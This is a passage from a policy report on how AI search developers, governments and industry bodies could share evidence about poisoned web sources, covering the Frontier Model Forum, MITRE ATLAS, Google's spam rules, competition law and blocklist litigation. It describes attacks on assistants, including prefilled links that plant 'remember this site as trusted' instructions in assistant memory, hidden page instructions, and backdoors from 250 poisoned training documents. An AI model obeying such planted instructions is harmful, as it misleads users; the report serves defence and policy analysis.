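The record would also not show whether any assistant used the pages and for which questions, which is the information an AI company needs most. European analysts could add this by asking several assistants about each false claim they record. The answers would also show which developers needed the warning.

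### What AI developers have done with the evidence

Maristany de las Casas recommended in October 2025 that AI companies convene working groups to build a shared repository of state-attributed sources, including sanctioned media and known propaganda operations. No such repository is publicly known. Developers can read the EEAS's published reports, but none has said that it loads the underlying records into its search system.

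The records may not suit such a system well. In the 2025 data, 88 percent of instances were on X, partly because X gives researchers easier access to data than most platforms do. A list of X accounts would be relevant to Grok, which cites individual X posts, but much less relevant to an assistant that mostly cites websites.

Public audits have had more visible results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025, the month NewsGuard published its audit, but then began citing Pravda's posts on the Russian social network VK. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google also said it had updated some responses. Removing the summary for one question doesn't affect the source page, and a user who words the question differently may still get the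 false claim.

### The American retreat

US officials used to tell social media companies about foreign propaganda fairly freely. In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the government, arguing that officials had pressed platforms to remove lawful speech. A federal judge restricted such contacts in July 2023, and agencies cut back their sharing while the case went through the courts.

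In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions, holding that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the government was likely to cause them future harm through the platforms. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the court had confirmed that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. Officials could resume sharing after *Murthy*, but they had little guidance on how far they could go because the court did not decide whether the government's contacts with platforms had been persuasion or coercion.

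The Trump administration then closed much of the US government's system for sharing such evidence. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. The State Department's Global Engagement Center had already closed in December 2024, after Congress failed to renew it. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the small office that had taken over its work, which he accused of spending public money to silence Americans. The closure left the EEAS without its closest counterpart in Washington.

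None of this prevents an American AI company from reading European reports or exchanging evidence with ISD. The First Amendment limits the government, not a company's choice of sources.

### Censorship and security

Rubio's objection partly applies to the European approach too. The EEAS describes FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour", and EUvsDisinfo, its project on Russian disinformation, says that a campaign can include true facts presented in a misleading way. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in the 2025 data, 86 percent were only "state-aligned", meaning that the EEAS has not attributed them to any state. An AI search service that blocked them all would probably exclude some true statements and some people who simply agree with Moscow. Governments can stretch the idea further, as China's security ministry did when it listed attacks on the Communist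 Party as AI poisoning by foreign forces.

A commentary in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that an AI company can dismiss a 5 percent error rate as commercially acceptable even though the errors fall in the data voids that Russia is trying to fill. Search engines had a reason to fight spam because it annoyed everyone, but few customers will ever notice a false detail about a minor episode in the war. Journalists and officials may still rely on that detail, and later articles may repeat it. This risk is a plausible reason for governments to pay for monitoring, but a weaker reason to let them choose sources, since nobody has yet shown that Project 2026 changed an answer.

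A shared list limited to outlets that the EU has already sanctioned would avoid much of the censorship problem. A public legal decision supports each entry, and the outlet can challenge that decision in court, as RT's French branch did unsuccessfully in 2022. But the list would be easy to get around by reposting articles on other sites. ChatGPT, for example, cited azerbaycan.com's repost of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes.

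According to ISD, Maristany de las Casas told WIRED that removal was not the only option and that companies could explain to users where a source comes from and why the EU has sanctioned it. Where such an explanation appears in the answer matters. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the assistant attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and first warned that the story might be unconfirmed in the sixth paragraph.

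## What AI developers share with one another and publish

AI developers have corrected individual bad answers after journalists pointed them out, but there is no public sign that any of them tells competitors which page caused the problem. Six large developers privately share other information about attacks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Security teams describe attacks using a public catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, and Microsoft and Google have published findings and rules on manipulated AI answers. Most of these efforts cover pages with hidden instructions to a model, but few besides Google's spam rules cover pages that only make false claims.

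### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about threats to the most advanced AI models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members can take part, and the agreement is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

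The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because the Forum has published summaries but not the agreement itself.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Poisoned pages that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Pages with hidden instructions |
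| Threats | Attackers, their methods, cyber threat indicators | Domains or accounts that somebody uses to manipulate models |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons or hacking, models acting autonomously | None |

The Forum gives data poisoning as an example of an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards, a description that suits corrupted training data better than a flattering article about a wristband. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also calls the scope "deliberately narrow" and ties it to the most serious risks. A large campaign of hidden instructions could fall within that scope, but the Apollo-9 articles almost certainly would not.

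Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety and security, including detecting threats, testing models, fixing a company's own weaknesses and improving defences against data poisoning. A member that learned which questions had fooled a rival's assistant could test its own assistant with them, but could not use the rival's failures in an advertisement. The Forum has not published the details of its legal and technical arrangements, but says they keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

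The Forum has reported on results twice. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and hacking questions that can have a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It did not give an example of an attack that a warning stopped, the number of warnings or how quickly they were delivered. Outsiders have only the Forum's own assessment, whereas auditors have counted the indicators and participants in the government's Automated Indicator Sharing, despite its poor record.

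The Forum's membership is another limit. It does not include Perplexity, xAI or any Chinese developer, although Perplexity's and xAI's assistants both repeated false stories in Ahrefs' experiment. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, which could bring in xAI more easily than it could a small search company that builds on other developers' models.

The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is voluntary and continuous, and goes in several directions, whereas a report goes to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. China's campaign relies mainly on reporting. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. It also thinks voluntary channels work better than mandatory reports for less serious events and early warning signs. Most poisoned pages fall into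 these two categories, but the Forum's agreement concentrates on the most serious risks.

### The reported exchange on model distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies accuse Chinese competitors of distilling American models in breach of the terms of service. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect attempts at such distillation.

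The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which confirmed taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, so the claim about the other two companies depends on unnamed sources. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that distillation was a security threat and that companies needed clearer guidance on what they could share about it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he confirmed that all six members were party to the agreement but did not describe an exchange on distillation.

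The episode suggests that the agreement's scope is less of an obstacle when members have a strong reason to cooperate. The Forum's published examples do not include distillation, and much of the harm it causes is lost revenue. Meserole presents it as a security problem because a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Members could make a similar argument for sharing warnings about false medical pages, which can injure people. But Bloomberg's sources said that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what the companies shared even about distillation.

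Meserole asked Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to favour useful signals over large volumes of data. The Forum has a stake in this question, as does the IT-ISAC, which made a similar case against a separate AI centre. Yet The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three Forum members hope to launch a new safety standards organisation by early 2027. Common standards could eventually include a format for warnings, but the reported plan is not for a warning service.

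### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, catalogues attacks on AI in ATLAS, much as it lists hacking techniques in ATT&CK. Krawczyk and colleagues explain how an attack on an AI system can unfold. The attacker studies the system, gains access, runs malicious code, maintains that access and avoids detection, and may eventually steal data or manipulate the system's answers.

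The code AML.T0051, for example, stands for prompt injection, and AML.T0080 covers the poisoning of an assistant's memory. ATLAS also covers source poisoning, with an entry for planting content in the data that a model searches. However, an AI search company that reads the entry learns how attackers work, but not which pages to remove from its index.

MITRE started a scheme called AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 to collect real cases of attacks on AI systems. An organisation describes an attack in an online form, and MITRE shares anonymised information with a community of trusted contributors. A developer could report hidden instructions this way without publicly admitting that they had fooled its assistant. It could also report a false page if it presented the page as an attack on its system. No public figures show how many poisoned pages, if any, companies have reported.

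### What an indicator contains and how reliable the databases are

An indicator for an AI attack can resemble one for ordinary malware. Krawczyk and colleagues list four malicious files from two repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Each entry gives the repository's name, the file type and a fingerprint of the file, and the list includes a related network address. Anyone who downloads models can check them against these details. The review also proposes indicators specific to AI, such as suspicious model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts. These help a developer inspect the model and its training data, but not the pages the model retrieves later.

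The reviewers also assess the sources from which somebody could build a shared collection.

| Source | What it contains | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques | Among the most mature and reliable, according to the reviewers |
| AI Incident Database | 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them, as of March 2026 | Also among the most reliable; basic facts are nearly always present, detailed classifications often missing |
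| AI Vulnerability Database | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | Promising, but needs more contributors |
| Collections of prompt injections | Sample attacks, some mixed with harmless prompts | HiddenLayer, a security company, recommends 4 of the 11 it rated |

These ratings come from a literature review. Krawczyk and colleagues did not check a sample of entries against the original events, so "reliable" here means well organised and well maintained more than proven accurate. Because of the missing classifications, a company could find an AI search incident by its title or date, but a search for all incidents with the same cause would miss many.

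A shared collection would also need a way to recognise altered copies. One candidate is deep hashing, a form of similarity hashing designed to preserve an item's meaning. Software converts each item's features into a short string of bits, then compares two items by counting the bits that differ. This might identify a copy even if it has been completely reworded.

Suppose each web page gets a 64-bit code, and a service counts two pages as a match if their codes differ in no more than 10 bits. If unrelated pages have random codes, about one comparison in 100 million will match by chance. In an index of 10 billion pages, each planted article would then produce about 100 accidental matches. The real number would probably be higher, because honest articles on the same subject have similar meanings. An article exposing Apollo-9 as a hoax might match the articles promoting it, so somebody would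 still have to read the matches before blocking anything.

### Microsoft's findings on prefilled links

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. This works because most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. The prompt includes a request for a summary, but it may also include an instruction to remember the website as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the site weeks later in an unrelated conversation. Microsoft (2026) named this "AI recommendation poisoning" in February of that year.

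The instruction arrives through the link rather than through a page that AI search retrieves, so this is not strictly source poisoning. The two can overlap, since hidden text in a web page can also change an assistant's memory. An assistant that has learned to trust a website may also give too much weight to comments strangers post there.

Microsoft's researchers found the links by reviewing 60 days of AI-related web addresses in email traffic. They counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, although the detailed part of the post gives exactly 50. All 31 were real businesses, in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions to remember the company as a good source. The most aggressive prompts put complete marketing texts into the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools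 such as CiteMET, a free software package for adding the buttons to a website.

The figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instructions. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The count of 31 companies is probably too low, because the researchers searched email, while the buttons are on websites.

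Even these simple figures changed when someone else recorded them. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at more than 50. That appears to be the number of prompts, mislabeled in the entry's AI-generated summary. The entry is in the same incident monitor that overstated the success of Russia's Project 2026. A shared record should link to the original evidence so that recipients can catch such mistakes.

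Microsoft published a detection method that others can reuse. The method selects links to well-known AI assistants, decodes the prompt inside each link, and flags any prompt that contains one or more of seven words: "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite". Microsoft provides ready-made searches for emails, Teams messages and records of clicks. Organisations without its security products can apply the same logic to web traffic logs or browser histories. Microsoft's post cannot serve as a blocklist because it does not name the 31 companies.

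This search can catch a company that started using the trick yesterday, which no list of known offenders could do. But one word is enough to trigger it. A harmless prompt to summarise an article about the future of farming and cite its sources would match twice, while the search could miss an instruction in German. It is therefore better for finding links to examine than for blocking them automatically. A developer is better placed to stop the attack because it can inspect every prefilled prompt that reaches its assistant, whichever website the prompt came from.

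In a second post, from June, Microsoft (2026) says that Microsoft 365 Copilot filters out malicious instructions before saving anything to memory, checks whether an explicit change to its memory fits what the user wanted, and logs the update for the customer's security team. Microsoft also aims to trace each memory back to the content that produced it. If it succeeds, it could use warnings about poisoned pages to find and delete the memories that came from them.

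Microsoft credits three outside researchers with reporting the flaws behind this work. They used coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the affected company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. This works well for a weakness in one product, but makers of other assistants with the same weakness may not hear of it until publication unless the researcher contacts them too.

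### When Google treats manipulation as spam

On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in Search, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. The policies define spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's search systems into featuring content prominently, and give attempts to manipulate AI answers as an example. Google did not ban generative engine optimisation (GEO), and on the same day it published a guide to optimising web pages for its AI features.

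Most of the rules concern how and why somebody published a page, not whether its claims are true. Invisible white text written to manipulate search systems breaks the rule on hidden text. The planted recommendation for Sol Azteca would probably count as user-generated spam, which covers spammy comments and forum posts. The Apollo-9 articles could break the rules on mass-produced content and on attracting visitors under false pretences. Someone who sincerely believes in colloidal silver and writes one page about it may not break any spam rule. A company can break the rules by mass-producing useless articles, even if the articles are accurate.

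A test based on a publisher's methods is easier to share, because another company can confirm hidden text or near-identical articles without a doctor's help. Judging the publisher's purpose is harder. Search Engine Journal points out that nobody outside Google knows how Google distinguishes earning a mention in an AI answer from engineering one. Google began rolling out a general spam update in June, but had not said how it would enforce the rule on AI answers.

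Google uses automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers to find sites that break its spam rules, and these sites can rank lower or disappear from the results. Since April it may also act against a site in response to a spam report from the public. Its policy provides for notifying site owners in some cases, but not other AI search services, and Google doesn't publish a list of the pages it has demoted. A competitor may notice that a page has vanished from Google, but cannot tell whether the reason was spam, a technical fault or an ordinary change in ranking.

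Some AI search services may benefit indirectly when Google removes a poisoned page from its results. The three research agents in the Cornell experiment searched through Google, so they would no longer find that page. Services that use their own index could still find it.

Google's decisions would also be difficult to copy directly. One rule covers outside material that a publisher hosts mainly because the publisher's site already ranks well, such as a casino advertisement on a medical website. Google may demote such a page for users outside the European Economic Area. For users inside the area, it may only rank that part of the site separately. Anyone sharing a warning would have to specify which rule the page broke and where Google had acted.

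Google already shares its Safe Browsing list with competing browsers, so it has the technical means to share spam decisions. It probably has less reason to, because ranking is central to its business and spammers could use a public list to see which pages it had caught. Mistakes would also last longer than they do in Safe Browsing. Google typically removes a cleaned-up site from the Safe Browsing list within a day of a review request, but it says a site hit by a spam update may recover only after Google's systems have observed improvements over months. Other services that copied the decision would then need to update their own records.

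### Speed, reach and confidentiality

| | Frontier Model Forum | MITRE ATLAS and AI Incident Sharing | Microsoft's February post | Google's spam decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Unpublished | Unpublished for incidents; the catalogue is for reference, not alerts | Published after 60 days of data collection | Automated detection runs constantly, but only for Google |
| Reach | Six members | Anyone can read the catalogue; trusted contributors receive incident data | Anyone | Google's search results and some site owners |
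| Confidentiality | Private exchange | Incident data is anonymised | Method is public, company names are not | Rules are public, most decisions are not |
| Can others get page addresses? | Possibly, for serious threats | Not from the catalogue; possibly from incident data | No | No |

None of these arrangements gives a wide audience the details needed to remove a page. Suppose Google finds a health website that contains hidden instructions to AI assistants. It can remove the site from its own results. If it considers the danger serious enough, it can also warn OpenAI and Microsoft through the Forum. Perplexity would need a separate warning. A public post would reach Perplexity, but it would also reach the attacker, who could move the text to another address.

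The attacker would learn less from a post that described only the technique, as Microsoft's did. Public posts are therefore suitable for sharing detection methods, while addresses and accounts under investigation are better shared privately. A developer could do both for the same attack, using an ATLAS code to link the public description to the private warning.

### The case for common channels

The OECD essay *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, which gives its authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's, notes that attackers can increasingly automate and reuse prompt injections, and that some attacks work on several models. Many AI vulnerabilities also fit badly into the procedures for disclosing software flaws. The essay argues that no single country or company can deal with these problems alone. It calls for the G7 and the OECD's AI partnership to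 help build reliable international channels for exchanging attack techniques, countermeasures and lessons, with protection for sensitive details.

The argument is strongest for hidden instructions, because any assistant that reads the page may be vulnerable to the same text. By the proposal's own account, though, the evidence on how well attacks transfer between models is still developing. The argument is weaker for false claims on ordinary subjects, because AI search services mostly cite different pages. The proposal also mainly covers techniques and vulnerabilities. A channel that circulates lessons every few months could work well for those but still be too slow for a page that enters AI answers within days.

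The essay's best example is a 2025 finding by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could give models of very different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Developers collect much of their training data from the same public web, so several could take in the same 250 documents even if their search services never cited the same page. A warning with the documents' addresses could therefore help every developer about to train a model. Data poisoning is already on the Frontier Model Forum's list of things its members may share.

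## Incentives, competition law and wrongful listing

A company that warns others about a poisoned page does the work of checking it and may have to admit that the page misled its own assistant, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. Economists have modelled this problem for computer security since the early years of the ISACs. Their models help explain why companies withhold findings, but assume the findings are correct. A real list of poisoned pages will contain mistakes, which harm honest publishers, and competition law may apply if AI companies act on the list together.

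### Why a company might withhold a finding

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each protect one set of data. Each company sets its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. If a company shares a fraction of its security information, the same fraction of its spending also protects the other company.

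In the simplest version of the model, a dollar that one company spends on findings it shares protects its partner as much as a dollar the partner spends itself. Suppose each company would spend 10 if it were alone, and both share half of what they learn. Each then spends 6.67 and gets another 3.33 worth of protection from its partner, so both are as safe as they would be alone, at two-thirds of the cost.

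If one company stops sharing, its partner has to go back to spending 10. Half of that spending still benefits the company that stopped, so it can cut its own spending to 5. It saves 1.67, while its partner spends 3.33 more. The partner has the same incentive to stop, and if both do, both spend 10 again.

Gordon and colleagues conclude that no sharing at all is the only stable outcome unless somebody changes the incentives. Their proof shows slightly less than this. It rules out both companies sharing, but a company that receives nothing from its partner is no worse off for sharing, because sharing itself is free in the model. (The formula for this result also has its sign reversed, although the text beside it is right.)

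Real companies have more reasons to withhold than the model includes. Sharing takes staff time and legal advice, and the model also assumes that a company gains nothing when its partner suffers a breach. An AI search company might well gain users if a rival's assistant recommended a product that does not exist. Clean results are already a selling point. *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026), a commentary on the GEO trade, reports that DeepSeek opened its search technology to other developers on 17 October 2026 and said that it filters out GEO manipulation. The commentary points out that announcing a filter does not prove that it catches everything. But a company that sells filtered search has an obvious reason not to give competitors its filter list.

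Sharing can also make companies less careful. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The company is still better off, because it saves more than the extra risk costs. In AI search, however, users suffer much of the harm from a false answer, and the model includes only the companies' costs. A register that led its members to do less checking of their own could save them money and leave their users worse off.

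As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the others' actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. Each member would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. The organiser would have to know what every breach cost and how spending affects the risk. That is already hard for stolen data, and it would be harder still for poisoned sources, because nobody could reliably price the harm of 10,000 people reading a false recommendation.

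The evidence from the time was thin, but it fitted the theory. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an ISAC.

### When competitors gain from sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two companies selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing may drive a company's customers away if news of its breaches leaks. This was a realistic worry. In January 2003 the security company NGSS broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after accusing it of passing NGSS's reports on software flaws to third parties.

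Sharing also has a benefit in this model, because customers have more confidence in a company that learns from its competitors. When company A shares more, company B's product becomes more attractive and B can raise its price, which gives A room to raise its own. When one company shares or invests more, the other does more of both. The effect is stronger when the products are close substitutes, because the companies have more to gain from avoiding a price war. Larger companies also share more, since they earn the benefit on more sales.

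The model seems to predict a good deal of sharing between AI developers, because their assistants are fairly close substitutes and the largest developers are very large. But Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first small amount of sharing gains the companies more than it costs them. In their model, the two companies share nothing if sharing does not make customers more confident. Users of AI search would rarely know that one company had warned another about a page. They might notice fewer false answers, but they could not tell which company to credit.

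Some of the companies' gain in this model comes from higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose describe "tacit collusion" in the case where one company joins the sharing arrangement before the other and commits to a level of sharing. Many AI assistants have a free version, so the effect on prices may be small, but a competition authority would not count weaker competition as a benefit.

### Ten companies with one finding each

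A simple example shows what a sharing rule can change. Ten AI search companies each know of one poisoned page. Sharing a finding benefits each of the other nine companies by 1 and leaves its owner worse off by 5.

| Who shares | Result for each company that shares | Result for each company that withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None shares | 0 |
| One company | −5 | 1 |
| Nine companies | 3 | 9 |
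| All ten | 4 | None withholds |

When one company shares information, it loses 5 and the other nine gain 9 in total, so the group gains 4. But each company is better off by 5 if it keeps quiet, whatever the others do. All ten therefore keep quiet and gain nothing, although each would gain 4 if they all shared.

The group can solve this by cutting off any company that does not share. Each company then shares, because the 9 it would receive exceeds the 5 it would give up. The Cyber Threat Alliance's rule that every member must contribute follows the same logic.

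The rule works only if enough companies join. Each member of a group of six receives 5 and pays 5, so members gain only once a seventh company joins. Until then, the founders have to accept a loss or find somebody to pay for the early work.

Overlap matters just as much. If each finding is useful to only half of the other companies, a member receives 4.5 on average in return for its 5 and will leave. On ordinary questions, the overlap between AI search services is far below half. A group would therefore do better to make sharing mandatory only for findings that are useful to many members, such as hidden instructions that several assistants might follow, or that take almost no effort to send, such as addresses a member has already confirmed.

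Excluding a service from the list leaves its users exposed to pages that the group already knows about, and a member with nothing to report may send in worthless findings to keep its access. If the list became so useful that no AI search company could compete without it, excluding a competitor could also break competition law.

### When a shared list becomes a boycott

A collective boycott is an agreement between competitors not to deal with somebody. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal without examining their effects. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buyers' cooperative had expelled a shop. The Supreme Court said the expulsion would be automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its competitors needed. Otherwise a court weighs the harm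 to competition against the benefits.

Under competition law, exchanging evidence about a page is much safer than agreeing on what to do about it. If Google tells Microsoft that a page contains hidden instructions, and Microsoft checks the page and removes it, each company has made its own decision. The legal risk rises if members of a sharing group promise to block every listed page, punish a member that does not, or together control most of the AI search market.

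A good motive would not necessarily protect AI search companies that agree to exclude a source. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild argued that the copying was unlawful, but the Supreme Court said that even this would not justify a private boycott.

European law has a close parallel. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission's guidance counts collective boycotts among the agreements whose purpose is to restrict it. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer, and argued that it was operating in Slovakia illegally. The EU's Court of Justice held that this made no difference, because enforcing the law was the job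 of public authorities, not private companies.

Unlike Akcenta, which competed with the banks, the seller of an invented wristband doesn't compete with an AI search company, so an innocent explanation for blocking is more believable. But Google owns YouTube, and Baidu and ByteDance own platforms that their assistants favour. If these companies jointly demoted a smaller publishing platform because it hosted too much poisoned content, they could be weakening a competitor.

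In the EU, an agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves effective competition in place. A register that shared evidence about individual pages and left every decision to its members would have a good chance of meeting these conditions. A duty to block whole platforms would probably restrict competition more than necessary.

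In April 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement saying that antitrust law should not hinder legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, because technical information about threats is very different from information about prices or business plans. The agencies are not known to have withdrawn the statement, but in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which the statement cites for the agencies' method of analysis.

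The statement is reassuring but offers little legal protection, because it describes how two agencies intend to enforce the law and does not stop a publisher from suing. It also concerns technical data such as the signature of a malicious file, and may not cover a judgement that a product review is dishonest. The 2015 act's antitrust exemption for exchanging threat information gives stronger protection where it applies, but the act states that it does not permit boycotts.

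### Why most automatic flags are wrong

Neither economic model allows for false warnings. Gal-Or and Ghose say they leave out uncertainty in the information, and in Gordon and colleagues' model everything a company receives makes it safer. But a register of poisoned pages would contain more false flags than correct ones, as with the detector in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, because poisoned pages are rare.

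If 1,000 of a million pages are poisoned, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest pages produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. The obvious remedy is to check every flag a second time. The table shows how much this helps under different assumptions. In every case, the second check confirms 95 percent of the poisoned pages it receives.

| Check | Poisoned pages still flagged | Honest pages still flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
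|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Second detector with independent errors | About 900 | About 100 | 10% |
| Second detector that repeats half of the first one's false flags | About 900 | About 5,050 | 85% |
| Human reviewer who wrongly confirms 5% of honest pages | About 900 | About 500 | 36% |

Requiring two members to flag a page before it goes on the list would therefore help little if both used similar detectors. Human review works better, and it is feasible if members divide the work. At ten minutes a page, reviewing the 10,940 flags would take about 1,800 hours, roughly one person's working year. More than a third of the entries would still be wrong, because even a careful reviewer wrongly confirms many flags when nearly all the pages are legitimate.

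Scanning pages that are already under suspicion would help more than any of these checks. If members scanned only pages used in answers that somebody had complained about, perhaps one page in ten would be poisoned. Among 10,000 such pages, the same detector would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag only 90. But this works only if the complaints are honest.

A mistake on a shared list also does more damage than a mistake by one company. Customers may still find a small manufacturer's website if one service wrongly drops it, but if ten services act on the same wrong entry, the manufacturer disappears from all of them and may never learn why.

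### What has happened to listed parties

The best-known lawsuit over a blocklist involved Spamhaus, a non-profit then based in Britain, whose lists email providers use to reject spam. In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus denied that an American court had authority over it and stopped defending the case, so the court ruled for e360 by default, awarded it more than $11.7 million and ordered Spamhaus to take e360 off the list.

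In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default ruling but threw out the award and the order, and sent the case back for the lower court to examine both more carefully. In 2010 a judge set the damages at $27,002. A year later the appeals court cut them to $3 because e360 had not produced reliable evidence of its losses.

Spamhaus lost by default, so no court ever decided whether e360 was a spammer. The case should worry both listed companies and register operators. An honest company in e360's position would have spent five years in court to win $3, and the operator of a small register could face a ruinous award before an appeal corrected it.

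*Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* arose after Malwarebytes, which makes security software, flagged a competitor's products as "potentially unwanted programs". American law protects companies that block objectionable material, but an appeals court held in 2019 that this protection does not cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 the same court allowed a false advertising claim to go ahead. It treated "potentially unwanted" as opinion, but "malicious" and "threat" as statements of fact that a court could test. An entry in a register would be easier to defend if it avoided such labels and stated what the members had found, for example that a page recommends a wristband whose manufacturer appears in no company register.

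The shared database of terrorist content is closer to what AI companies might build. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it in December 2016, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism now runs it. When a member finds a terrorist image or video, it adds a hash of the file to the database. Other members can search their own services for matches and decide under their own rules whether to remove them.

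Civil liberties groups and researchers criticise the database mainly for its opacity. Outsiders cannot check whether the entries include news reports, or videos that could serve as evidence of war crimes. A person whose video is removed usually cannot tell whether a shared hash was the reason or which company added it. In 2020 the legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements "content cartels", because a few large companies can set the limits of speech for everyone without being accountable for the result. The Forum has since published more about the number and types of hashes it holds, but outsiders cannot use these totals to find a wrong entry.

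Members of an AI search register would have less excuse for such secrecy. Terrorist videos are often illegal to distribute, so a public archive of them for checking the hashes would be dangerous. A planted article about a wristband, by contrast, is already public, so an auditor could read it along with the evidence against it.

### How a rival could get an honest site listed

Marketers already use complaint systems to remove unwelcome pages. In *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*, Chen (2026) reports that a leading GEO vendor said it could bury poor reviews under positive articles. If a client authorised it to deal with the main source of the criticism, it could also file complaints to get the post deleted. This vendor stressed to Chen that it followed the rules carefully, but a less careful one could file the same complaints against a truthful review.

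Platforms have reason to give in to complaints. The lawyer Zhang Yanlai told Dong that an AI platform normally avoids liability by blocking false content promptly after a complaint. If so, the easiest policy is to block the content before checking whether the complaint is justified.

A shared list would give companies a more powerful way to harm competitors. Jordan Parkes, who runs a research company, told Digiday that competitors can damage a brand's reputation but "can't really de-rank you in ChatGPT". If ten AI services used the same list, someone who got a brand's website onto it could de-rank the brand in those services.

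Suppose two companies make real wristbands, and one wants the other's website removed from AI answers. It pays a vendor to publish 50 crude, near-identical articles praising its competitor, with invented test results and links to the competitor's site. The vendor gives the articles the signs of a paid campaign that Liu and colleagues suggest looking for. The company that paid for the campaign then reports it. An investigator who assumes that whoever benefits from the articles paid for them would list the competitor.

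The victim could make matters worse by defending itself. Digiday reports that some brands join Reddit threads to correct false claims, hoping that AI services will pick up the correction along with the claim. Several employees posting the same correction can look like another coordinated campaign. On a website with open comments, the attacker could simply post hidden instructions in a comment and report the page before the owner noticed.

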